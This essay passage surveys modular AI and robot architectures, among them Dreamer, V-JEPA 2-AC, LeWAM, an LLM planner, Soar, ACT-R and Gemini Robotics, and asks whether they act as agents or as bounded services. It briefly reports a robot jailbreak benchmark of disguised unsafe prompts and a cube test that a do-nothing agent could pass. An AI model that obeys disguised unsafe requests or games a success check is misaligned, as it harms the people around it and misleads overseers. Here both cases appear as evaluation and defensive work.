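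During play, the actor chooses each action directly, without simulating its outcome. Dreamer therefore uses its world model to improve a policy, as Sutton's agent does, and acts by something like LeCun's Mode-1. Its evaluation also differs from LeCun's, because the part closest to his fixed intrinsic cost is learned. The game supplies the real reward, but the actor trains on rewards that the world model predicts. If those predictions are wrong, the actor trains on the errors until further play corrects them.

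Using the same settings throughout, DreamerV3 outperformed specialised programs across more than 150 tasks. Its best-known result is in Minecraft, a game in which every world is new and a player has to find or make a sequence of 12 items to get a diamond. DreamerV3 was the first program to get one without human examples or a curriculum of easier tasks. Every agent that Hafner and colleagues trained found a diamond within 100 million steps, which took nine days on one graphics processor. However, the agents did not find one in every game. *TransDreamerV3* (2025) notes that DreamerV3 solves the task only occasionally and suggests that poor long-term memory may be the reason.

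Dreamer's objective favours near-term rewards more than this behaviour suggests. At 20 steps a second, the discount factor of 0.997 halves the weight of a reward for every 12 seconds of delay. An experienced human player needs about 20 minutes to get a diamond, and over that time the weight shrinks to almost zero, so the agent depends on rewards earned along the way to get there. A long, purposeful sequence of actions is therefore weak evidence that an agent has a long-range objective.

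Hafner and colleagues also tested which training signals the agent's knowledge depends on. One version of the agent did not use errors in predicting reward and value to train the world model's descriptions. Another did not use errors in reconstructing the images. Across 14 tasks, performance depended mainly on the reconstruction signal, which is the same whatever the task. This supports LeCun's claim that reward contributes little to what such a machine learns about the world. However, both versions still used reward to train the actor and the critic, so the experiment does not show that an agent can do without reward.

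### Dreamer 4: modules inside one network

Dreamer 4, described in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025), combines most of these modules in a single large network. A separate network compresses the video, and the large network, which has 1.6 billion adjustable parameters, predicts what happens next. Small output layers attached to the large network produce the actions, the predicted rewards and the critic's values.

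Training has three phases. First, the two large networks learn from 2,541 hours of recorded Minecraft play. Next, the policy layer learns to imitate the players, and the reward layer learns to predict whether they will complete a given task. Finally, the large networks stay fixed while the policy and the critic are trained in imagined games, and the agent does not play the real game until the test.

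The world model and the actor are now parts of one network, separated by a rule about how information flows. The parts that receive the task can use information from the rest of the network, but the rest can't use information from them. The task can therefore change the world model's predictions only by changing the agent's actions, which Hafner and colleagues consider crucial. They also didn't use clips selected for a player's success in the world model's final training, because these would have made its predictions too optimistic. Both measures address a version of Vendrov's worry that a world model trained alongside an actor will start to predict whatever suits the actor.

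Training the whole network in the third phase gave slightly better results, but the engineers had to keep the prediction, reward and imitation losses, or the network would have lost those functions. A separate frozen module keeps its function without such losses because its weights don't change.

Learning from recordings creates another risk, because the agent doesn't play the real game, where its mistaken reward forecasts would be corrected. Dreamer 4 therefore penalises the policy for moving too far from a frozen copy that imitates people. Byrnes thought that the obvious ways of penalising unfamiliar plans would cripple a machine's ability to invent. With this mild penalty, Dreamer 4 still improved on the imitator, most of all on the hardest items. But people had already recorded thousands of hours of play in the test game, so the result is weak evidence about invention.

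In 1,000 hour-long Minecraft games, Dreamer 4 made a stone pickaxe in more than 90% of games, an iron pickaxe in 29%, and got a diamond in 0.7%. A general vision-language model that learned from the same recordings made an iron pickaxe in 11% of games. Dreamer 4 was the first agent to get diamonds after learning only from recordings.

People specify more of the objective in Dreamer 4 than in DreamerV3. Each of its 20 tasks has a yes-or-no reward, and the engineers wrote the sequence of tasks that leads to a diamond. During the test, this hand-written sequence replaces part of what LeCun wants his configurator to learn. In training, an action that beats the critic's forecast by 0.1 counts as much as one that beats it by 10, so a task with larger returns cannot dominate the others. Dreamer 4 is a unified agent while it has one task, but its training does not require deciding how much one task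 is worth compared with another.

Because Dreamer 4's world model does not depend on the task, a person can take the actor's place and use the same module as a simulator. Hafner and colleagues had a human player attempt 16 tasks inside the imagined game, such as building a wall or riding a boat. The player completed 14, compared with five in the best earlier model. The simulation could draw on only the last 9.6 seconds, and objects in the player's inventory sometimes changed for no reason.

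### A robot arm that takes its goal from a picture

V-JEPA 2-AC separates its modules more fully by training them in two stages. In *V-JEPA 2*, Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) first trained an encoder on more than a million hours of internet video. It learned as other JEPAs do, here by predicting hidden parts of each clip. They then froze the encoder and trained a predictor on less than 62 hours of video from a robot arm. The predictor takes the encoder's current description and a movement of the arm, and forecasts the next description. The robot videos included failed attempts, and the training used no rewards or task labels.

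Nothing in either module represents a goal. To give the robot one, a person shows it a photograph of the desired result. The encoder turns the photograph into a description, and the planner looks for actions that minimise

energy = ‖predicted description − goal description‖

which is the sum of the differences between matching numbers. As an illustration with only three numbers, suppose the goal is (2, 3, 1.5). One movement leads to a predicted (2, 5, 1) and another to (2, 3.5, 1). Then

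first movement = 0 + 2 + 0.5 = 2.5

second movement = 0 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 1

and the robot makes the second movement. The real descriptions contain about 360,000 numbers each.

The planner draws 800 possible movements at random, keeps the best ones, draws new guesses around them and repeats this ten times. The rest of the method is model-predictive control, as in LeCun's design.

Assran and colleagues tested the system on robot arms in two laboratories that did not appear in its training data. They compared it with Octo, a policy that imitates demonstrations, and with almost the same planner using a different world model, Cosmos, which predicts video. Each score for a single laboratory is based on ten trials.

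| Task | Octo, both labs | V-JEPA 2-AC, both labs | V-JEPA 2-AC, second lab | Cosmos, second lab |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% | 100% | 80% |
| Grasp a cup | 15% | 65% | 60% | 0% |
| Grasp a box | 0% | 25% | 20% | 20% |
| Pick up and place a cup | 15% | 80% | 80% | 0% |
| Pick up and place a box | 10% | 65% | 50% | 0% |

The last two columns come closest to showing the effect of replacing a single module. The goal and planning method stayed the same, but with Cosmos instead of V-JEPA 2-AC as its world model, the robot could barely handle objects. Cosmos was so slow that the planner could consider only 80 movements per round, and choosing each action still took four minutes, compared with 16 seconds for V-JEPA 2-AC. Some of the difference may therefore come from the shorter search rather than worse predictions.

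Replacing the goal photograph is easier. Anyone can do it, and the same frozen networks will then plan for a different result. V-JEPA 2-AC has no counterpart to LeCun's intrinsic cost, so it has no drives of its own. It has one evaluation and selects actions in one place, which makes it a unified agent while it works. But its objective comes from outside and lasts only as long as the photograph is left in place. In this respect it is close to one of Drexler's services.

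The system also has no configurator. To pick up a cup and put it down elsewhere, the robot needs three photographs: one of the arm holding the cup, one of the cup near its destination and one of the cup in place. The program allows four steps for the first photograph, ten for the second and four for the third. People divide the task into these stages and set the number of steps in advance. The system cannot yet do this for itself, for the same reasons that led LeCun to propose planning at several levels.

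A photograph is also a crude way to specify a goal. The measured distance to the goal includes irrelevant changes, such as a pen that has moved since someone took the picture, and leaves out anything beyond the frame, such as a glass the arm would knock over. The energy compares only the final predicted state with the goal, so the system has the task cost from LeCun's slides but none of the guardrail costs along the way. The engineers did limit each movement to about 13 centimetres, but they did so because the predictor's training data contained few larger ones.

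The system was also sensitive to the camera's position. The predictor has to infer from the image which way the arm will move, often without the robot's base in view. Assran and colleagues tried several camera positions by hand before they found one that worked for all their experiments, so the success rates are weaker evidence of how the robot would perform in an unfamiliar room. The problem also shows how an error in one module can affect the rest of the system. Even with a good goal and planner, the arm can move the wrong way because the world model has misjudged the angle.

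### Training prediction and action together

A frozen encoder may throw away details that a robot needs. Fu, Siebert and colleagues (2026), in *LeWAM*, therefore trained perception, prediction and action together. Their system is small, with about 17 million parameters, and learns from recordings without any rewards. It minimises a single total:

loss = prediction error + action error + 0.04 × collapse penalty

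The prediction error measures how well the system forecasts the next description from the current one and the recorded actions. The collapse penalty keeps the descriptions varied. The action error measures how well the system turns random noise into the recorded actions. For example, if the noise is 0.2 and the recorded action is 1, the network learns to raise the value by 0.8.

Learning from noise lets the policy keep several good options. Fu and colleagues recorded demonstrations in which half the routes to a goal went through an upper door and half through a lower one. LeWAM's policy used both doors, while a policy trained to give a single best guess mostly took the lower door and sometimes hit the wall. If staff sometimes walk the hospital robot through the lobby and sometimes through the service corridor, it needs to learn both routes and not their average.

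To plan, LeWAM first has its policy, which learned by imitation, propose several sequences of actions for reaching a goal image. The world model predicts the results, and the planner uses gradients, as LeCun proposed, to adjust each sequence so that the final predicted description is closer to the goal. A small penalty discourages large changes to the policy's suggestions. The planner then chooses the sequence whose predicted result is closest to the goal, ignoring the penalty.

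On simulated tasks that involve a lot of contact with objects, LeWAM succeeded 89.7% of the time, compared with 28.6% for earlier JEPA planning, and planned 32 times faster. When the goal was 100 steps away, it succeeded 46.2% of the time on average, compared with 10.9% for LeWorldModel, an earlier JEPA that learns only to predict. At this distance, LeWAM still solved 82% of the cube tasks, but its success rate on the button puzzles was only 3.3%, down from 74% when the goal was 25 steps away.

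LeWAM's policy alone had a success rate of 86.7% across four tasks, and adding the planner raised this to 91.5%. Most of LeWAM's success on these tasks therefore comes from the policy, which works something like habit. When Fu and colleagues replaced the jointly trained encoder with a frozen one, the success rate with planning fell to 82.7% or 77.7%, depending on how they summarised the frozen encoder's output.

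The world model can also search for plans without the policy. It solved 86% of the cube tasks this way, compared with 63.8% for LeWorldModel. On a task that involves pushing a T-shaped block, it solved 84%, compared with 92.4% for LeWorldModel. The world model still works by itself after joint training, but whether joint training improves it depends on the task.

To test what the descriptions contain, Fu and colleagues then measured how well a simple formula could recover facts about the scene from them. A score of 1 means perfect recovery and 0 means none. Joint training raised the average score by 0.21 for the robot's own body and by 0.20 for its actions. For the objects in the button puzzle, LeWAM scored 0.37 and LeWorldModel scored 0.60. Objects were easier to recover from LeWAM's descriptions than from LeWorldModel's in one other task, and slightly harder in the block-pushing task.

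As in Dreamer 4, the module boundary in LeWAM keeps the goal out of the world model, so a new goal image cannot change the model's forecast for a given action. That should prevent one form of wishful thinking. But the need to choose actions has shaped the descriptions the world model uses in its forecasts, and some facts about the puzzle have become harder to recover from them. If a supervising program inspected the machine's plans, as Vendrov suggested, it might get good information about the arm but not about the buttons. The facts about the buttons may still be there in a form that a simple formula cannot recover, since LeWAM solved more of these puzzles than LeWorldModel did.

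Joint training also benefits the boundary. Without the collapse penalty, LeWorldModel's descriptions of the block-pushing task became useless and scored zero on everything. LeWAM's descriptions did not collapse, because a policy cannot predict different actions from identical descriptions. LeWAM still needed the penalty to plan well, and its success on that task fell from 97.3% to 72% without it.

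Other robot designers draw the boundary elsewhere. *VT-WAM* (2026), which adds a sense of touch to such systems, distinguishes cascaded designs from joint ones. A cascaded design first generates a future, such as a short video of the hand closing on a cup, and then works out the actions that would produce it. A joint design learns both under one shared objective. Some joint systems, like one that Fu and colleagues describe, learn to predict video during training but generate no future when they act. Prediction then improves the policy without producing a plan for a person to inspect. *World-Action Models for Robot Learning and Control* (2026), a survey of the field, treats as a central question whether predicted futures improve control in long tasks and unfamiliar conditions.

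LeWAM's large gains were all in simulation. On a real robot arm, Fu and colleagues tested only the policy, without planning or a goal image. The policy succeeded in 33.3% of trials, compared with 38.9% for an established imitation method and 28.9% for a much larger vision-language-action model. They also trained a separate LeWAM for each task, so the experiments do not show one agent switching between different kinds of goals.

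The original simulated cube test counted a trial as a success if the cube ended up within four centimetres of its target. A robot that did nothing passed 42.7% of trials because the cube was already close enough, so an agent trained on this score could have learned to stay still. Fu and colleagues added a condition on the gripper's position, which cut the do-nothing pass rate to 2.7%.

### A separate learner for each need

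Each of these agents pursues one evaluation at a time. In *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt in complex changing worlds* (*PNAS*, 2023), Zack Dulberg and colleagues reported that an agent with several needs can do better if it learns about each need separately. Their simulated agent had to keep several quantities, comparable to an animal's levels of food and water, close to their targets while it moved around a small world.

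One version had a single network that learned from a combined measure of all the needs. The other had a separate network for each need. Each of these networks gave every possible action a value, and the agent took the action with the highest total. The agent with separate networks kept its needs closer to their targets. It also coped better when the world changed, and its advantage grew with the number of needs.

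Dulberg and colleagues gave two reasons. First, switching between needs makes the agent explore. When water runs low, the water learner's values dominate and send the agent to places the food learner would never have chosen, so the food learner also learns what is there. The single learner needed artificial randomness to explore. Second, each learner has a simpler problem. With four needs at ten possible levels each, a single learner may have to deal with 10 × 10 × 10 × 10 = 10,000 combinations, while a learner that handles only water can ignore most of the differences between them.

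This is the best experimental evidence against the idea that a capable agent should learn everything from one combined reward. It is much weaker evidence that such an agent lacks unity, because the learners control one body, their values are put on a common scale, and only one action is selected. In the terms used for the hospital robot, evaluation is divided during learning and combined when the agent chooses. LeCun's cost module also adds up separate drives, but his machine then trains one critic, or a weighted set of critics, to predict the total.

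Adding the values can still produce behaviour that serves none of the needs. Suppose the hospital robot stands at a junction where it can go left to the charger, right to deliver a parcel, or wait. Either trip is worth 10 to one learner and nothing to the other, and the robot has time for only one. Each learner assumes that it will get its way after a wait, so it values waiting at 0.9 × 10 = 9. The totals are

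left = 10 + 0 = 10

right = 0 + 10 = 10

wait = 9 + 9 = 18

and the robot waits. The next moment looks the same, so it goes on waiting. A single learner would know that it can make only one trip after the wait, value waiting at 9 and set off at once. The separate learners could avoid the mistake if each one learned to predict what the whole agent would really do next and not what it would do if it had sole control.

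The trap does not seem to have affected Dulberg's agents much, perhaps because their needs kept changing and soon broke any tie. Their worlds were also small, and the single learner they were compared with was a standard one with no world model, so the result leaves open whether separate learners would beat an agent like DreamerV3. It does show that a designer may have good practical reasons to give a machine several learned sources of value, and that the machine's coherence will then depend on the rule that combines them.

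### Six roles for one language model

The Modular Agentic Planner divides up planning without training any models. In *Improving Planning with Large Language Models*, Mondal, Webb and Momennejad (2023) noticed that GPT-4 often proposed a route through a door that did not exist, yet could recognise the mistake when asked about that door separately. GPT-4 had the necessary abilities but did not reliably use them together, so the researchers called it many times for each problem, giving it a different role each time, with written instructions and up to three examples.

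There are six roles:

- The *Task Decomposer* sets a subgoal on the way to the final goal.
- The *Actor* proposes possible actions.
- The *Monitor* rejects actions that break the rules and explains why.
- The *Predictor* works out the state that each remaining action would lead to.
- The *Evaluator* estimates how many steps would then remain.
- The *Orchestrator* checks whether the agent has reached the subgoal or the final goal.

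An ordinary program passes answers from one role to the next. It usually explores two actions at each step and looks two steps ahead, then adds the most promising action to the plan. The user's written goal is the only objective, and every role receives either that goal or instructions for helping reach it.

Mondal and colleagues compare the roles to parts of the prefrontal cortex. They match the Monitor to the anterior cingulate cortex, which responds to conflict, the Predictor and Evaluator to the orbitofrontal cortex, and the Task Decomposer and Orchestrator to the very front of the prefrontal cortex. Hayden and Niv doubt that the orbitofrontal cortex calculates value, so they would dispute the match for the Evaluator. The comparison is between functions, because the same language model fills all six roles. *Nature Communications* later published the work as *A brain-inspired agentic architecture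 to improve planning with LLMs*.

One test was a text version of the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves disks between three pegs without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Two others came from a planning benchmark. They were *Logistics*, which involves moving goods by truck and plane, and *Mystery Blocksworld*, a block-stacking task described with misleading names. The figures are percentages of problems solved.

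| Method | Hanoi, 3 disks | Hanoi, 4 disks | Logistics | Mystery Blocksworld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 alone | 11 | 2 | 7 | 0.2 |
| GPT-4 with solved examples | 46 | 1 | 12 | 7.8 |
| GPT-4 with step-by-step examples | 42 | 5 | 17 | 10.6 |
| Several copies of GPT-4 debating | 25 | 1 | 16.2 | 7.3 |
| Modular Agentic Planner | 74 | 24 | 24 | 27.4 |

The most useful comparison is with the debate method, which also uses several copies of GPT-4 but gives them all the same job. On the three-disk puzzle, it did worse than one copy with solved examples. Using several copies helped only when they divided the work. GPT-4 is now several generations old, so these scores are evidence about this arrangement, not about what language models can do today. The arrangement also helped a smaller model. With Llama3-70B in all six roles, the planner solved 50% of the three-disk puzzles, slightly more than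 GPT-4 did with solved examples.

Mondal and colleagues then removed one part at a time on the three-disk puzzle. The score fell from 74% to 50% without the Task Decomposer and to 32% without the search through future states. Removing the Monitor lowered the score the most, to 27%, even though the Monitor doesn't identify the best move or propose any moves. Without it, 31% of the proposed moves broke the rules, whereas the complete planner proposed no illegal moves.

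Two further tests changed the problem after the planner had seen it. Both used a set of connected rooms, some of which contained rewards. When the experimenters closed one door and opened another, the planner solved 85% of the problems, compared with 69% for the best simple method. When they changed the rewards instead, it solved 48%, slightly fewer than the 54% that GPT-4 solved when given worked examples. The planner therefore did fairly well at the kind of adaptation that *Discovering Agents* tests for, but worse at adjusting when the best destination changed.

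Each call to GPT-4 in this system looks like a service, but the loop that connects the calls makes the whole system an agent. The agent is bounded because the program stops after ten moves on the three-disk puzzle, even if the puzzle is unsolved. Someone could remove that limit and supply a goal that never ends, but these tests provide no evidence that the planner would pursue such a goal competently.

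The planner needs a lot of computation, making about 43 calls to the model for each three-disk puzzle. In one run it failed on six of 24 puzzles, and these failures show how much its parts depend on one another. In all six, the Actor failed to suggest a useful move at some point, and the Evaluator failed to pick one that was available. The Monitor, Predictor and Orchestrator made no mistakes. In two of the six, the Task Decomposer had also chosen a subgoal that was not on the shortest route, so the other five roles worked towards the wrong arrangement of disks.

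## Modular architectures in use, as agents and as services

Programmers, not the six roles, limited the Modular Agentic Planner to ten moves. If the limits on modular systems usually come from outside the architecture, people should be able to use the same architecture both as an agent and as one of Drexler's bounded services, and systems in use offer a way to check this.

Cognitive architectures have the longest record. Each is a fixed set of memories and procedures modelled on the mind, to which programmers add knowledge about a task. *A Review of 40 Years of Cognitive Architecture Research* (2016), the survey behind Drexler's count of 84, distinguishes an architecture from the agents built on it. These agents often have only some of the abilities described in the theory, and some have extra ones.

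### How Soar and ACT-R work

Allen Newell's research group at Carnegie Mellon University first developed Soar, one of the best-known cognitive architectures. *Score* (2023), which describes a newer rule system, summarizes Soar's cycle. Soar keeps facts about the current situation, including the goal, in working memory and if-then rules in long-term memory. Rules that match the situation can add details to working memory or propose an operator, which is a step the system might take next. Soar then chooses one operator and applies it. Only operators can change what working memory already contains.

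If Soar controlled the hospital robot, its working memory might record that the robot is on the ground floor and that its parcel belongs on the third. One rule proposes the visitors' lift and another the service lift. A further rule ranks the lift with the shorter queue higher. That is the service lift, so Soar selects it.

Soar reaches an impasse when it cannot continue, for example because the two lifts have equal queues, or because the robot has chosen a lift but has no rule that turns "take the lift" into movements. Soar responds by creating a substate, a workspace for the smaller problem, where the robot can work out that it has to drive to the door, press the button and roll inside. John Laird, who has led much of the later work on Soar, explains in *An Analysis and Comparison of ACT-R and Soar* (2022) that the system starts with a single top state, and that everything it perceives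 or does passes through that state. Subgoals can be nested several levels deep, but they all control the robot's wheels through the top state.

ACT-R, which the psychologist John Anderson developed at the same university, also runs on if-then rules. It combines them with specialised modules for vision, movement, memory of facts and the current goal. Each module places one small piece of information at a time in a buffer, and the rules can read only the buffers. The vision module may be processing a whole corridor while the rules can read information about only one door. *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)* (2025) relates this to human awareness, since people are aware of a fact they have just recalled but not of everything in their memory.

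ACT-R's modules work in parallel, but only one rule fires at a time. To solve 3x = 12, one rule sends the memory module a request for 12 divided by 3. The module puts 4 in its buffer, and the next rule sends the movement module a command to write it down. If several rules match, ACT-R fires the one with the highest utility, a number it can learn from past rewards.

ACT-R researchers also make more precise claims about the brain than LeCun does. They assign buffers to particular brain regions and use the timing of a model's steps to predict when activity in one region should peak relative to another. Brain scans can therefore contradict an ACT-R model, whereas LeCun's list of brain counterparts includes no such predictions.

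Both architectures select steps in one place, which is one way a system can be unified. Neither determines what the system is for, so a programmer has to supply the goal or write rules that create one.

### A pilot built on Soar

The program TacAir-Soar flew military aircraft in simulations. Its developers wanted simulated pilots that behaved like people and didn't need a controller to make their higher-level decisions. According to *Automated Intelligent Pilots for Combat Flight Simulation*, it could carry out most of the US military's fixed-wing aircraft missions. It pursued goals at several levels in real time, tracked the situation around it, and coordinated with people and other simulated forces.

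A pilot ordered to guard an area, for example, might adopt the subgoal of intercepting an intruder, then the subgoal of getting within range. The pilot could also accept new orders during the flight.

Jones, Laird and colleagues (1999), in a journal article of the same title, describe TacAir-Soar's most dramatic use, in a 1997 US training exercise called Synthetic Theater of War. The exercise ran continuously for 48 hours, and TacAir-Soar flew all the US fixed-wing aircraft in it. By then the system was also in use at a naval air station and an Air Force research laboratory. Flying every one of those aircraft for two days is good evidence of the system's breadth and endurance, but weaker evidence of how well its pilots fought. Judging that would require a comparison with people flying the same missions.

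TacAir-Soar followed the Soar architecture closely, because its developers built it inside Soar and expressed its missions as Soar operators and subgoals. They also wrote its knowledge by hand, so Soar's ability to learn played little part. Soar's developers added its separate memories for general facts and past episodes after TacAir-Soar flew.

TacAir-Soar was a goal-pursuing agent with fairly strict bounds. Commanders set its objective for each mission and could change it mid-flight. Programmers had also done most of the planning in advance by specifying which manoeuvre suits which situation. A pilot of this kind had little scope to discover better ways to serve its mission, such as seizing a fuel depot.

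### A tutor built on ACT-R's theory

Anderson and his colleagues used ACT-R's theory of skill to build tutoring software, later known as Cognitive Tutors. An algebra tutor contains rules for solving equations correctly and rules that reproduce common mistakes. Given 3x + 2 = 14, a student might write 3x = 16. The tutor searches for a rule that would produce this line, finds the one that adds 2 to the right side instead of subtracting it, and offers a hint about that mistake.

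These rules contain goals, such as getting x alone on one side, but they are the student's goals, and the tutor uses them to interpret the student's work. TacAir-Soar used the same general kind of rule to choose its own actions. An inspector therefore couldn't determine which goals a system pursues even from a list of the goals inside it.

The tutor also estimates how likely it is that the student has learned each rule. Suppose the estimate is 0.5, that students who know the rule get such a step right 90% of the time, and that the others guess correctly 20% of the time. After a right answer the estimate becomes

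(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.82

If each exercise also has a 10% chance of teaching the rule to a student who did not know it, the estimate rises further, to 0.84. A second right answer raises it to 0.96. The tutors usually treat a rule as learned at 0.95, so this student moves on. The software is slightly agent-like because it has a target and chooses exercises to reach it, but it has nothing left to do once the student finishes the course.

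The tutors reached many more people than TacAir-Soar, with mixed results. In 1997 Kenneth Koedinger, Anderson and colleagues reported that 470 students in Pittsburgh who used an algebra tutor did 15% better than comparison classes on standardised tests, and twice as well on tests of the skills the course emphasised. The students also had a new curriculum, so the software may explain only part of the difference.

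John Pane and colleagues published a stricter test in 2014. They randomly assigned matched schools in seven states to adopt the algebra course or keep their own. The course made no difference in its first year. In its second year it moved an average student up about eight percentile points, and the effect was statistically significant in high schools but not in middle schools.

The tutors followed ACT-R less closely than TacAir-Soar followed Soar. They kept the idea that a skill consists of many small rules, each learned separately, but ran those rules on simpler software of their own. Teaching algebra did not require ACT-R's buffers or its detailed timing. The tutors are therefore evidence about what people can do with ACT-R's theory of skill, but only weak evidence about the full architecture.

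### One architecture in both roles

A pilot built on Soar and a tutor derived from ACT-R differ in both architecture and task, so comparing them cannot separate the effects of the two. Two research projects help because they gave each architecture the other kind of task. In the 1980s Paul Rosenbloom, Laird and colleagues used Soar to redo part of the work of R1, a program that worked out how to assemble computers from customers' orders. That task ends when the configuration is complete. Dario Salvucci later used ACT-R to drive a simulated car in traffic, which requires the system to keep watching, steering and deciding when to change lanes.

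People have used each architecture both for a job with a natural end and for continuous control of a vehicle. The projects were small, and a simulated drive ends when the experimenter stops it. Even so, they are some evidence against inferring a system's bounds from its architecture, because the rules and the goal changed between projects while the method of selecting rules stayed the same.

### Robots with two speeds

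Many recent robots combine a slower model that reasons about the task with a faster model that moves the body. In 2025 Figure, an American robot company, announced a system called Helix, in which the slower model runs seven to nine times a second and the faster one 200 times. Helix resembles LeCun's planning and reflex modes, except that both run at once. Its slower model sends the faster one a list of numbers whose meaning the two learned together, so a supervisor could not simply read the robot's intention from those numbers.

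Google DeepMind divides the work in a similar way. Byrne and Xia (2025), in *Building the Next Generation of Physical Agents with Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5*, introduced a reasoning model that plans a task and estimates the robot's progress. It can search the web and call an action model, or any other function a developer provides, to carry out the steps. Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* describes a successor that is better at recognising key moments, such as when to stop pouring coffee into a cup. It identified such moments with 91.3% accuracy and was off by just under a second on average. This helps a robot switch tasks at the right time, verify success and suggest corrections.

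This reasoning model does part of what LeCun wants from his configurator, because it finds the steps towards a larger goal. It uses the abilities of a general-purpose model, which LeCun's 2022 paper did not consider. A developer can use the same model alone to answer a question about a photograph, or connect it to a robot and let it direct the robot's movements. On its page *Gemini Robotics*, Google DeepMind gives each model a specialist role but emphasises that they "operate as one powerful and versatile system".

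### Metal brackets in two car factories

*Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) announced a new version of the action model on 10 November 2026. Google DeepMind had tested it with Mercedes-Benz and the robot maker Apptronik on working production lines in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany. Apptronik's humanoid robot, Apollo 2, moved loose metal brackets from bins to containers. Gasgoo's *Google Upgrades Robot “Brain,” Mercedes-Benz Plant Tests Achieve 96% Success Rate* (2026) reports that the reasoning model handled the workflow while Gemini Robotics 2.5 controlled the arms and hands, and that the robot succeeded 96% of the time.

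The companies call the trial a proof of concept, and 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) notes that they did not disclose how long the task took, how many attempts the robot made or how fast the line was moving. The number of attempts matters a great deal. Getting 24 out of 25 right is a 96% success rate, but it would be compatible with a true rate as low as 80%. With 960 out of 1,000, the true rate would almost certainly be within about two points of 96%. It also matters what counts as a success. If each bracket is a separate attempt and a container needs ten, the chance of filling it without an error is

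0.96¹⁰ = 0.66

or about two in three. If a full container counts as one attempt, the robot is much closer to being useful.

Apptronik's chief executive, Jeff Cardenas, said that a few weeks of extra training markedly improved the model's performance, and that performance dropped only slightly when the robot moved to the real line (宋, 2026, *谷歌，上线最强机器人模型*). Cardenas has a product to sell, but his remark makes clear that engineers prepared the system for this job.

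Mercedes-Benz set the goal. Jörg Burzer, the board member then responsible for production, had told WardsAuto that it was important to choose the right tasks for such robots, meaning repetitive and hazardous ones. The line determined the order of the brackets, and each filled container was a natural stopping point. According to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Releases Benchmark for Robotics Jailbreak Resistance* (2026), Google also said that automating this work could give technicians more time for complex assembly. Saving that time was the companies' purpose, but the robot needed only to fill containers, and nothing in the accounts of the trial suggests that it considered how the factory should use its staff.

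Judged by its assignment, the robot on the line was close to a service, but its action model can do much more than that assignment required. Google DeepMind tested the same model on more than 200 tasks in the laboratory, including serving food with tongs, tying a bow on a gift box and transferring liquids with a pipette. Although both of the robot's models could do many things, it spent the trial moving brackets because that was the job Mercedes-Benz had for it. The factory could also replace "fill this container" with an instruction to keep the line supplied all year, but the trial gives no evidence of how, or how well, the robot would pursue such a goal.

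A drawback of setting goals in ordinary language is that someone else may be able to set them too. Along with the new model, Google DeepMind released ASIMOV-Jailbreak, a test made up of hundreds of prompts that disguise an unsafe request to a robot as a routine one. The company reported that Gemini 4 Argon, a general model that helped with the robot model's development, resisted 99.5% of such attempts, compared with 82% for Gemini Robotics ER 2. EconoTimes points out that the company did not identify the 99.5% as a score on the new test. It is also not a score for Gemini Robotics 2.5, so it is little evidence of whether the factory robot would have kept working on its brackets when given such a prompt.

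### How far AMI Labs has got

None of these robots is the machine LeCun described. He left Meta in late 2025 and is building world models at his own company, AMI Labs. At the RAISE summit in July 2026, he explained the move by calling large language models a dead end (Dina, 2026, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*). AMI Labs has $1.03 billion to pursue the alternative, according to Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026).

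Results so far concern the world model. One of the clearest demonstrations remains the robot arm that planned towards a photograph, which LeCun's former colleagues at Meta built before he left. According to Tech Times, papers that researchers close to LeCun released in May 2026 supported the training target that JEPAs use but also showed that current models are still brittle. At ICML, a major machine-learning conference, AMI Labs speaker Pascale Fung argued that AI needs world models to operate in the real world (雷峰网, *AMI Labs 冯雁：AI 迈向现实世界，世界模型不可或缺*).

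In September 2026 Michael Rabbat, AMI Labs' vice-president for world models, said the company was in a "research and building phase" and was not discussing product plans in public. ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026), a summary of a TechCrunch report, includes this statement and adds that the company has explored manufacturing, biomedicine and software for doctors through partnerships. These uses could all be bounded services. For example, a world model can predict how a production line will behave without hunger, curiosity or a configurator.

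None of these statements describes a working machine with a fixed intrinsic cost, a trained critic and a configurator that sets its own subgoals. Those parts would make LeCun's design an agent with lasting drives. AMI Labs may be working on them privately, but so far its public work has tested only his ideas about prediction, not those about motivation.

### Why deployment is a weak test

In every case that reached users, the assigned task largely limited what the system did. But there are only a handful of such cases, and the people who deployed the systems chose the tasks. A car maker wants a job with a clear result so that it can measure success and stop the trial if the robot drops too many brackets. A system that kept straying from its task would probably never leave the laboratory. The limited behaviour seen in deployed systems therefore partly reflects which systems companies are willing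 to deploy.

A system can also appear to have a limited goal only because its abilities are limited. TacAir-Soar had no rules for doing anything outside its mission, so it would have stayed within that mission whatever its designers intended. A more capable planner with the same orders might find ways to carry them out that nobody had written down, so TacAir-Soar's good record would not be evidence of how that planner would behave.

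The newest systems are the most relevant and the hardest to examine. Anderson's and Laird's groups published how their rules worked, so outsiders can trace why the tutor gave a hint or why the pilot turned. They can't do the same for a factory robot from its success rate alone. They would need to know what its developers rewarded in training, what information passes between its two models, and whether it retains anything from one shift to the next.
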